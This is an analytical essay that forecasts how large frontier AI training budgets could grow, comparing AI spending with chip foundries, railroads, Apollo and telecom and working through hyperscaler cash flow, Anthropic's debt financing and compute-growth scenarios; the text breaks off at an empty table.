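A more lasting solution was the foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC is the largest. A foundry can keep its machines busy by serving many customers whose demand rises and falls at different times, and it spreads research costs across all of them. Designers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm can use the newest factories without building any.

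Customers have also supplied capital directly. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and helped pay for its research. During the chip shortage of 2021, buyers paid manufacturers billions of dollars in advance to reserve capacity.

Governments also contributed. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories, including $6.6 billion for TSMC and almost $8 billion for Intel. TSMC's grant is about a tenth of what the company is spending in 2026, so it probably affected where TSMC built more than how much it built. Intel's award equaled a third of a year's capital spending.

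Manufacturers also skipped or delayed some expensive steps. Earlier moves to larger wafers had roughly doubled the cost of equipping a factory. In 2006 Moore expected the next wafers to be 450 millimeters across, but the industry dropped the plan and still uses 300-millimeter wafers. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company does not intend to adopt the newest lithography machines until 2030, when it expects their cost to suit mass production.

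### What the leading manufacturers spend

| Company | Year | Capital expenditure | Revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2025 | $41 billion | $122 billion | 33% |
| TSMC | 2026, forecast | $60 billion to $64 billion | About $176 billion | 34% to 36% |
| Intel | 2024 | $24 billion | $53 billion | 45% |
| Samsung's chip division | 2024 | About $34 billion | About $81 billion | 42% |

TSMC's ratio is near the bottom of its usual range, which Conversable Economist gives as 30% to 50%. In October 2026 the company raised its forecast for sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It earned about $24 billion in the third quarter and spent $13.8 billion on factories and equipment, so it can pay for the expansion out of profit.

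Moore's rule of thumb was that a dollar of capital spending should add about a dollar of yearly revenue. TSMC's capital spending was $41 billion in 2025, and its revenue is rising by about $54 billion in 2026. The comparison is loose, since factories take years to build and TSMC has raised prices, but it suggests the company is not overspending yet.

Intel and Samsung both spent a larger share of their revenue than TSMC but less money in total. Intel also lost almost $19 billion in 2024. A company may spend a high share of its revenue because it is straining to keep up, so that share alone does not show how much further spending can rise.

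### A ceiling that moves

In 1997, Moore told Scientific American that "at one time even talking of a billion-dollar factory would generate concern." People had thought only a couple of companies could afford one. By 1997 several companies were building them, and Moore saw no shortage of capital. Any limit stated in dollars would likewise have been exceeded within a few years.

A better estimate multiplies three quantities:

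leading company's capital spending = industry revenue × company's revenue relative to the industry's × share of revenue it invests

Intel invested about $3 billion in 1995, by Schaller's figure, and TSMC invested $41 billion in 2025, nearly 14 times as much. Industry revenue grew 5.3-fold over the same period. The rest of the increase came because the leader's revenue rose from 11% to 15% of the industry's, a factor of 1.4, and the share of its revenue that it invested rose from 19% to 33%, a factor of 1.8. (TSMC's revenue is compared with world chip sales only for scale, since much of it is also a cost to the designers who make those sales.) A 1995 forecast based only on the industry's growth would have been $16 billion, well under half the actual sum.

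The formula also helps check forecasts. Analysts' average estimate for TSMC's capital spending in 2027 is $75 billion, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion. If TSMC keeps investing about 35% of its revenue, its sales would have to grow by about 21% to reach the first figure and about 45% to reach the second.

National GDP is a poor guide to how much a chipmaker can spend. TSMC's 2026 budget is about 0.2% of US GDP, half of Apollo's share in its peak year, but about 6% or 7% of Taiwan's GDP. The company can spend that much because its customers are all over the world.

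New markets have helped chipmakers overcome cost limits before, as *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) points out, and AI is the latest. The consultancy Creative Strategies argues in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that current factory costs might once have forced a pause, and that AI is the first market large enough to absorb them. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, supplied 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). TSMC's recent spending largely reflects AI budgets, so it is poor evidence of how far those budgets can rise. The decades before 2023 provide a more independent test of that question.

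### The companies that did reach the limit

In the early 2000s, about two dozen companies made logic chips, the kind that compute, with the most advanced processes. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do so at scale. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, stopped developing the next generation of processes in 2018. Before that, IBM had paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's loss-making chip factories.

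The predicted limit did constrain these companies. In 2003, the trade press estimated that a chipmaker needed $7 billion in annual revenue to support one new factory, and only about half a dozen had that much. TSMC had about $6 billion that year, but it went on to outspend them all because its revenue was growing quickly.

Some companies left the leading edge and prospered, although Moore warned in 2006 that falling behind it would be "competitively catastrophic." Texas Instruments stopped trying to make ever-smaller digital chips, outsourced their production to foundries and concentrated on analog chips, which do not need the newest factories. It later reported a gross margin of 58%, according to Semiconductor Digest. Other companies buy older factories second-hand, as EmbeddedRelated describes.

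Intel has come close to leaving too. In July 2025 it canceled planned factories in Germany and Poland and said it might abandon its next leading-edge process if it could not find a major outside customer. A month later the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10%, paid for largely with grants it had already promised.

The history of the survivors thus overstates what a typical chipmaker could spend. A forecaster who picked one of the two dozen companies at random and predicted that it would stop paying for the leading edge would have been right about seven times in eight, but badly wrong about the industry's largest budget. A forecast of the frontier training budget concerns the leading developer, whichever company that turns out to be, so it can be much higher than a forecast for any developer named in advance.

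## Deciding which cases fit AI

Peak-year spending ranged from about 0.015% of GDP for American fusion research to about 7% for Britain's railways in 1847, so any forecast ceiling for AI spending depends mostly on which cases resemble AI. The table compares the cases on the features most likely to affect when funders stop. "Stages" means funders can buy a useful part, look at the results and then decide whether to buy more.

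| Case | Payer | Expected return | Rival claims on the money | Asset life | Stages? | What stopped growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US government | A decisive weapon | Other war spending | Decades | No | Plants were finished |
| Apollo | US government | Beating the Soviet Union to the Moon | Vietnam War, domestic programs | One flight for rockets, decades for launch sites | Partly | Development was finished, with no successor of similar size |
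| CERN's colliders | European governments | Knowledge | Other sciences | Decades | Partly | Members held dues level |
| SSC | US government, Texas | Knowledge | Deficit reduction, other sciences | Never finished | No | Congress canceled it |
| FCC and CEPC | Undecided | Knowledge | Other sciences | Decades | Yes | Not yet approved |
| Magnetic fusion | Mostly governments | Electricity, decades later | Deficit reduction, other energy sources | Decades | Yes | Energy worries faded |
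| Webb | Mostly NASA | Knowledge | Other NASA missions | Decades | No | Telescope was finished |
| Giant US telescopes | Universities, foreign partners, perhaps NSF | Knowledge | Other NSF facilities | About 50 years | Partly | NSF's small construction account |
| NIH | US government | Medical treatments | Other federal programs | Four years for a grant, decades for a laboratory | Yes | Budget reached its target |
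| Railroads | Private investors, with public aid | Fares and freight | Other investments | 20 to 40 years or more | Yes | Credit and expected returns failed |
| Electrification | Utilities and their investors | Regulated electricity sales | Other investments | 40 to 50 years | Yes | The Depression |
| Telecom fiber | Private investors | Fees for carrying data | Other investments | Decades | Partly | Revenue fell short and lenders withdrew |
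| Chip factories | Chipmakers | Chip sales | Research, dividends | About five years at the leading edge | Yes | Weaker companies ran short of revenue |
| AI | Technology companies and their lenders | AI sales | Dividends, buybacks, other investments | A few years for chips, decades for buildings | Yes | Still growing |

Public spending stopped growing when the work was done or when a legislature preferred other uses for the money. Private spending stopped when investors no longer expected a good return or could no longer borrow. This division is partly true by definition, because spending stops only when its funders stop paying. But it is still useful for AI, where revenue and credit are more important to watch than votes in Congress.

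### Where AI belongs

Companies pay for AI, though some states help by exempting data-center equipment from sales tax. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government guarantee the industry's borrowing. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that she softened the idea after critics attacked it. A guarantee would have made AI's funding more like that of the transcontinental railroads, which had government loans.

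**Expected return.** OpenAI and Anthropic have paying customers, which none of the science projects had. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. These totals are approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share. Telecom companies also had customers, but they built for far more traffic than those customers supplied.

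**Competing uses of cash.** Shareholder payouts and data centers draw on the same company cash, and shareholders have already given up most of their share. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The companies also paid $37 billion in dividends. Eliminating the remaining buybacks and all dividends would have increased their capital spending by only 9%, so further growth has to come from higher earnings or outside money. Outside money also has other uses, and West (2026) warned a Senate committee that the flood of capital into AI could harm future innovation elsewhere.

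**Asset life and stages.** About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which ages quickly, and the rest is buildings and power. Companies can add chips and buildings in steps, whereas half of the Superconducting Super Collider's ring would have been useless. But long contracts like Anthropic's make it harder to stop between steps.

A single AI developer's training budget most resembles a chipmaker's factory budget. Both companies need revenue to keep buying equipment that becomes outdated within years. The main difference is that a chipmaker like TSMC pays for expansion from profit, while AI developers also depend on investors and lenders. Railroads, electrification and telecom are better comparisons for the AI industry as a whole.

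### Cash flow and credit in 2026

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow had been growing by 23% a year and their capital spending by 70%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. That forecast was about right, since Ehsan's figures show $556.9 billion of capital spending from January through September against $542.9 billion of operating cash flow. This was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011.

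The table compares Epoch's forecasts with free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending. The results come from China National Radio's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

| Company | When Epoch expected spending to overtake cash flow | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
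| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet and Meta went negative earlier than the trend implied. One quarter can mislead, though, and Alphabet's included a $5.2 billion European fine.

If both growth rates continued from the crossing point, outside money would have to cover 28% of capital spending after one year and 48% after two. At the 2026 level of cash flow, that is about $340 billion in the first year and about $1 trillion in the second. Lenders and shareholders might supply the first sum, but the second would be much harder to raise, so either cash flow would have to grow faster or spending would have to slow.

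Financial analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. Their average forecast, in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. With cash flow still growing by 23% a year, the companies could cover that spending themselves again by 2029. The rating agency S&P also expects free cash flow to recover by 2029. But analysts have little information about years that far ahead, and recent forecasts have been too low. The four largest spenders' guidance for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

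So far the companies have raised outside money easily. Alphabet had already sold $85 billion of shares, according to The Decoder, and in the third quarter it raised another $12 billion from shares and $29 billion from debt. In October Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017. Shareholders are less comfortable. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes how Meta's shares fell 7% after the company reported negative free cash flow and raised the bottom of its spending forecast. Meta still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

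Capital spending also leaves out many of the companies' obligations. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets. For example, Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data center project in Louisiana to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the cost. Meta will rent the site for four years at a time. It can leave at each renewal, but if it does and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must cover the shortfall.

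The joint venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Deals like this let companies spend beyond their cash flow while their reported debt stays low. They also make it harder for outsiders to see how close the companies are to a credit limit.

### What Anthropic's lenders required

An AI developer has less cash than a hyperscaler and a shorter record of repaying debt, so it should reach its borrowing limit sooner. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this with Anthropic. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. By August 2026, Epoch could identify nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it.

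About $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting them stops paying. Another $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

Broadcom, which benefits from sales of these chips, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. On $24 billion of debt, that difference is $660 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's current annual revenue. The guarantee is worth less than that because the higher rate also compensates the unguaranteed lenders for being repaid last.

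Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier computing. That seems right for Anthropic, which according to Nolan had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Even with no revenue, this would cover about 17 months of its commitments at their average rate through 2030.

The study is weaker evidence for much larger budgets. Lenders charged these interest rates on $4.5 billion without a guarantee, but they might not have lent $30 billion on the same terms. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. At the first deal's prices, that would take up to $690 billion of debt and expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion of losses. A collapse in AI demand would hurt Broadcom's own sales just as lenders called on its guarantees.

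Anthropic is also an unusually successful borrower. In an article about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information describes capital, rather than computing equipment, as the main bottleneck. These smaller cloud companies lack a hyperscaler's cash, so credit could limit them well before it limits the leading developer.

By December 2026, neither revenue nor credit had failed. But the industry depended on lenders much more than it had a year earlier, which makes the railroad crash of 1873 and the telecom crash more relevant.

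### Arguments for a lower ceiling

The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky contrasted AI data centers with railroads in a July 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes. He described data centers as short-lived facilities whose owners must keep replacing hardware to protect their margins. Repaying a loan over a shorter period raises the yearly payments. At 5.75% interest, repaying $100 takes about $7 a year over 30 years, $24 over five years and $37 over three. An AI company therefore needs far more yearly revenue than a railroad did for each dollar it borrows.

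The useful life of the chips is disputed. Princeton CITP puts it at one to three years. Anthropic's lease runs for five, but that doesn't show the chips will last that long, because Anthropic has promised to pay even if they lose value sooner. PREA Quarterly (2026) reports that new bond sales have eased one critic's fear that many data-center loans would come due together, but that some debts still outlast the equipment behind them.

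Short asset lives make lending riskier, but they don't necessarily reduce yearly spending. A railroad could stop laying track for a decade and still run trains. An AI company has to keep buying chips just to maintain its capacity:

equipment in use = yearly spending × years it lasts

If spending holds at $1 trillion a year and equipment lasts three years, the value of equipment in use levels off at $3 trillion, and all later spending goes to replacements. Computing capacity could therefore stop growing, except through better chips, even while yearly spending stayed at its peak. Chipmakers have worked under similar conditions for decades.

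Another argument for a lower ceiling is that infrastructure owners often capture little of the value they create. The Princeton essay points out that railroads charged by weight and distance, and electric utilities by the kilowatt-hour. When farmers and factories became more productive, they kept most of the gain. Railroads and utilities knew little about their customers' businesses and could not easily compete with them. Regulators eventually limited what they could charge.

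The same essay argues that AI may be different. Its suppliers charge unregulated rates for use, can see which applications succeed, and already sell competing software. If they keep more of the gain, their revenue can support more investment. Competition may still prevent this, especially if free models become good enough. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, roughly a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. The loss is modest so far, but it shows that suppliers cannot set prices freely.

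Construction times could also slow investment. A 2025 essay from Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing stock adds about a year between planning and use:

| Investment | Main task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
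| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Investors unsure of their returns would rather enlarge a project tenfold and see how the products sell before deciding on the next increase than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. Investors wait longer for each result as projects grow. Epoch estimated that these waits would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

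Epoch also gave reasons for doubt. The company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have all the money. Spending has since grown faster than the 2.2-fold a year that the essay extrapolated from OpenAI's spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI put annual growth at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Still, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-center capacity late.

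Longer construction times affect when spending peaks more than how high the peak is. They can even raise the peak if companies sign contracts years ahead and have to keep paying after demand weakens, as happened with Britain's railways.

### Arguments for a higher ceiling

Rivalry between states could raise AI spending above what private investors would pay. The Cold War kept American spending on nuclear weapons and their delivery systems near 2% of GDP. A government that saw AI as equally important could guarantee developers' debts or buy computing capacity itself, and the credit limit would matter much less.

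No government has yet spent on AI at anything like that rate. The reaction to Friar's suggestion also shows that public backing would meet political opposition. Public money might replace private investment instead of adding to it, because companies are already building much of what a government program would need. State rivalry is best treated as a separate scenario with its own probability.

The stronger argument is that better AI may earn more. A more capable model can attract new customers whose payments fund its successor, whereas a new telescope does not bring in money to build the next one. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, mostly before it released ChatGPT, and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. You and Bye link the acceleration of 2026 to coding agents that became good enough for many more tasks. If each advance opens another market this way, the spending ceiling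 will rise with revenue, as it did for chipmakers.

Part of this growth may come from customers gradually adopting abilities that models already have. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, so fast growth alone does not show that further research will pay. Anthropic's revenue growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter is nearly fivefold a year, which would support much larger budgets if it lasted. But revenue that only tripled every year would approach the size of the world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow substantially before then or transform the economy.

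### Local consent

Private companies do not need a yearly appropriation, but they need places to build data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the measures and that several of its towns banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, an eighth of the power of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical AI campus. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters were angry about utility costs and pollution.

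Companies can move to other towns, so these votes will probably cause delays and higher costs before they reduce national spending. Statewide bans would matter more. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

### Weaknesses of the sample

Keeping only the four cases most like AI (railroads, electrification, telecom and chip factories) raises the chance that AI would exceed every past peak by luck from one in 13 to one in five, so the highest past peak becomes a less reliable limit. The cases are also not fully independent, since Congress's effort to reduce the deficit in the 1990s hurt both the SSC and fusion.

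Nobody can identify a peak until spending has fallen, and even then it may later rise higher. In 1875 American railroad construction seemed to have peaked, but companies built far more track in 1887. AI spending is still rising, so its current level is a lower bound on its peak.

Famous cases are also overrepresented. Historians write more about enormous projects and spectacular crashes than about technologies that attracted moderate investment. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI spending with the railroad and telecom booms and says of such numbers, "They did not end well." Electrification was a long and steady boom, but it is a less dramatic comparison. A sample made up mainly of famous crashes overstates the risk of a crash, and too many famous megaprojects make the usual spending ceiling look higher than it is.

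The choice of cases can also decide the answer in advance. A forecaster who expects AI spending to fall can choose Apollo and get a ceiling of 0.4% of GDP, while one who expects it to keep rising can choose Britain's railways and get 7%. Forecasters can reduce this bias by choosing the relevant features before calculating any shares of GDP, and by also publishing the results for other sets of cases. The best features to start with are who pays and what return they expect, because these determine who can stop the spending and why. AI belongs with the private cases on both features unless a government takes over much of the cost.

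## Turning a share of GDP into a training budget

The share of GDP that went to railroads or Apollo describes a whole industry or a government program, but a forecaster of AI progress usually wants to know what one developer can spend. Four factors connect the two:

training budget = GDP × share spent on AI × one developer's part × part used for training and experiments

US GDP is about $32 trillion. Forecasters take the share spent on AI from the past cases they choose, and the other two factors come from the AI companies.

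Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch converts to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. The world total was about 16 million if chips start running three months after their sale, or 12 million if they take six. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the leading developer's share to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, and OpenAI is somewhat ahead of that path. The scenarios below use 15%. That share would be a little higher if measured against American compute alone, since Dean expects the United States to have five-sixths of the world's AI data-center power in 2027.

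The last factor is the share of compute used for development, which in 2025 was about half at OpenAI and about 60% at Anthropic. Even as Anthropic's revenue then grew rapidly, less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At 60%, Anthropic's current compute spending of about $40 billion a year implies a training budget of $24 billion, close to the $25 billion estimated for OpenAI.

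This factor could rise or fall. In Dean's scenario for 2027, the leading developer uses only 20% of its compute to serve outside customers. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, so a developer might earn more by diverting chips from training to serving customers. AI companies may publish better figures, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a public measure of AI progress.

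### Three scenarios

The table assumes that 60% of a developer's compute spending goes to training and experiments.

| Scenario | Share of GDP | All AI spending per year | Training budget with 15% of the total | Training budget with all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science project | 0.02% | $6.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Apollo | 0.4% | $128 billion | $12 billion | $77 billion |
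| Private boom | 2.24% | $717 billion | $65 billion | $430 billion |

The science-project share of GDP lies between the peak shares that the US spent on fusion and on particle physics. Leading developers already spend about 40 times what it would allow. The Apollo share, if divided among companies as AI compute is now, would give them less than they spend today. It is informative only for a government project that gives all the money to one organization, which would then have about three times a leading developer's current budget.

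The private-boom share, Van Nieuwerburgh's average for American railroads, would allow a training budget 2.6 times the current one. Britain's 7% in 1847 would allow about $200 billion. Even with the share of GDP fixed at 2.24%, the budget could range from $36 billion, if the developer has 10% of the compute and uses half of that for development, to $115 billion, if it has 20% and uses 80% of that.

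### Buying hardware and using it for a year

Shares of GDP count purchases of track, cable or servers. A developer that rents its computers pays for a year's use of them. If equipment lasts four years and loses value evenly, then, before interest, electricity and the owner's profit:

cost of a year's use = average of the last four years' purchases

A year's use of the equipment costs as much as that year's purchases if purchases are constant. It costs only 53% as much if purchases grow by 70% a year, as the hyperscalers' capital spending has, because the owners bought the older equipment when they were spending less.

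The scenarios therefore describe a plateau. If the industry reached 2.24% of GDP while still growing by 70% a year, the training budget would be about $35 billion instead of $65 billion, and it would keep rising for three years after purchases leveled off. Training budgets will therefore probably peak later than industry capex.

OpenAI's plans show how far apart the two sums can be. The company expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Adding 10 gigawatts in two years, at $38 billion per gigawatt, would cost its suppliers about $190 billion a year, or 0.6% of US GDP. That share, for a single developer, is larger than Apollo's in its peak year. OpenAI's own compute bill for 2026 is about $50 billion.

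Published training costs are also based on hardware use. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of large training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year, more slowly than the leading developers' total compute spending.

### Epoch AI's national project

In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if the government started an "AI Manhattan Project" and pooled the private sector's chips. It assumed spending of 0.8% of GDP, NASA's share at its peak, which was then $244 billion a year. The calculation runs as follows:

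1. Three years of spending come to $732 billion, of which 80% buys hardware.
2. A dollar spent on H100s buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and each later year's chips are 30% better value. Together the purchases provide 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.
3. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed, but the chips achieve only 40% of their peak. That leaves 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second.
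4. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it performs about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

This is nearly 6,000 times the computation Epoch estimates for GPT-4 and about 300 times its estimate for Grok 3, the largest model known at the time.

Epoch checked the result by extrapolating Nvidia's sales. On that trend, American owners would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, which Epoch said could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Under the main calculation's assumptions of utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the article's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

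The article estimated that those 27 million would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. It concluded that the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply that power. The power estimate looks too low because it seems to assume that chips running at 40% of their peak speed draw 40% of their maximum power, but busy chips draw much more. Dean's forecast of 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027 would give about 15 gigawatts.

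If the hardware lasted four years, a 100-day run would use up about $50 billion of its $732 billion purchase price. The project could do so much computation because it would use all its chips for one run.

An ordinary developer would not do that. Suppose one had a training budget of $77 billion, the whole Apollo share of GDP, and spent a tenth of it on its final run, the same fraction OpenAI spent in 2024. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilization, the $7.7 billion run would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a thirtieth of the national project's.

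### The same project at 2026 prices

The result changes with Epoch AI's current cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI added about 1.3 gigawatts and 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Each H100-equivalent therefore costs about $38,000, including the building. The table uses this price and keeps Epoch's other assumptions, including the 30% yearly improvement.

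| | July 2025 calculation | 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year, at 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion | $256 billion |
| First-year cost per H100-equivalent | $56,000 | $38,000 |
| H100-equivalents bought in three years | 17 million | 27 million |
| Run of 100 days | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power for 27 million H100-equivalents | 7.4 gigawatts | About 20 gigawatts |

The money now buys about 50% more computation, mostly because computing capacity costs less. This could change, since Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% in 2026. If rising prices canceled the yearly improvement, the run would still reach 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

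Power is a much bigger obstacle than it seemed. The 20-gigawatt figure is based on a gigawatt continuing to cost $38 billion, and it is more than twice what the planned gas plants could supply. More efficient chips might reduce the requirement to Dean's 15 gigawatts, which is still far more than those plants could supply.

The case for the project has also weakened. Three years of spending from January 2027 would end in December 2029, and Epoch had earlier found that private companies might complete a run of similar size by about 2030 without a national project. American investment in AI infrastructure was already about $250 billion a year in early 2026, as much as the project would spend. Much of the public money might therefore replace private investment rather than add to it.

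Epoch estimated that pooling the chips would still give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about a year of growth at the recent rate of fourfold a year. But developers usually test new methods on a series of intermediate runs before a very large one, and those take time however many chips are available. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for starting such a project, could also cut off the supply of chips.

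### How long until spending reaches a limit

If spending multiplies by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a limit is:

years = ln(limit ÷ current spending) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing fourfold per year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's training budget of roughly $25 billion would have to grow eightfold to reach the $200 billion implied by the share of GDP Britain spent on railways. At fourfold annual growth, that would take 1.5 years (ln 8 ÷ ln 4).

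| Yearly growth | Years from $25 billion to $65 billion | Years from $25 billion to $430 billion | Change in date if the limit is wrong by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 years |
| Threefold | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 years |
| Twofold | 1.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 years |

As with Carey's limits, when spending grows fast, an error in the estimated limit has little effect on the date spending reaches it. If spending triples each year, two forecasters whose limits differ tenfold will disagree about that date by only 2.1 years. They will still disagree tenfold about the size of the eventual budget, and about how much computation developers will have in the 2030s.

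The formula also assumes that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the limit. Growth is more likely to slow before then, as lenders become cautious and construction takes longer. In that case, the lower rows apply and the value of the limit matters more.

### Growing by taking a larger part

Dean forecast that the leading developer's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, as the world's stock of compute grew 2.25-fold and the developer's share of it grew 1.5-fold.

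In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's illustration assumes that their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, which would raise their share from 20% to about 80% within five years.

The world's stock of compute has since grown more slowly than in the illustration. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly increase at 2.6-fold. If the two developers still grew fourfold a year, their share would double in 1.6 years and reach 80% in a little over three. They may not grow that fast, because other customers hold long-term contracts for much of the remaining compute. OpenAI's plans also imply slower growth. If "low double-digit" means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year through 2027, down from threefold.

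Epoch calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, fourfold growth would require capex to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. The required rate depends on how fast chips improve:

yearly growth in capex = yearly growth in compute ÷ yearly improvement in compute per dollar

With chips improving by 30% a year, capex would have to triple each year. In 2025, hyperscalers spent about 70% more than in 2024 and the world installed 2.7 times as much new compute, so compute per dollar improved by roughly 60%, faster than the 30% assumed above. At that rate, capex would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would pass $6 trillion after two years. That is about a fifth of today's US GDP, a far larger share than any private boom on record has reached.

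Epoch does not expect AI progress to stop at that point. Chips would keep improving, and even constant capex would increase the stock of compute for several years. But the fourfold growth behind recent models would end unless AI had made the economy much larger.

### If AI raises GDP

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate how much larger the economy might become by asking what would justify current investment. They expect the five largest American technology companies to invest $2.45 trillion from 2024 through 2027. In 2022 the companies invested $155 billion, enough to maintain about $620 billion of equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year.

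In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. If productivity in the AI sector multiplies by m, then:

four years' investment = starting equipment × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)

The 0.25 term covers replacing equipment that wears out in the first year, the m − 1 term covers expansion, and the 0.75m term covers replacing equipment that wears out in the next three years. An investment of $2.45 trillion gives m = 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

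The table applies their GDP gains to today's GDP of $32 trillion, ignoring ordinary growth. Both budget columns assume that one developer has 15% of the total and uses 60% of that for development.

| Further jumps | Probability | Gain in GDP | AI investment per year afterward | Share of the larger GDP | Training budget | Training budget if the share stayed at 2.24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
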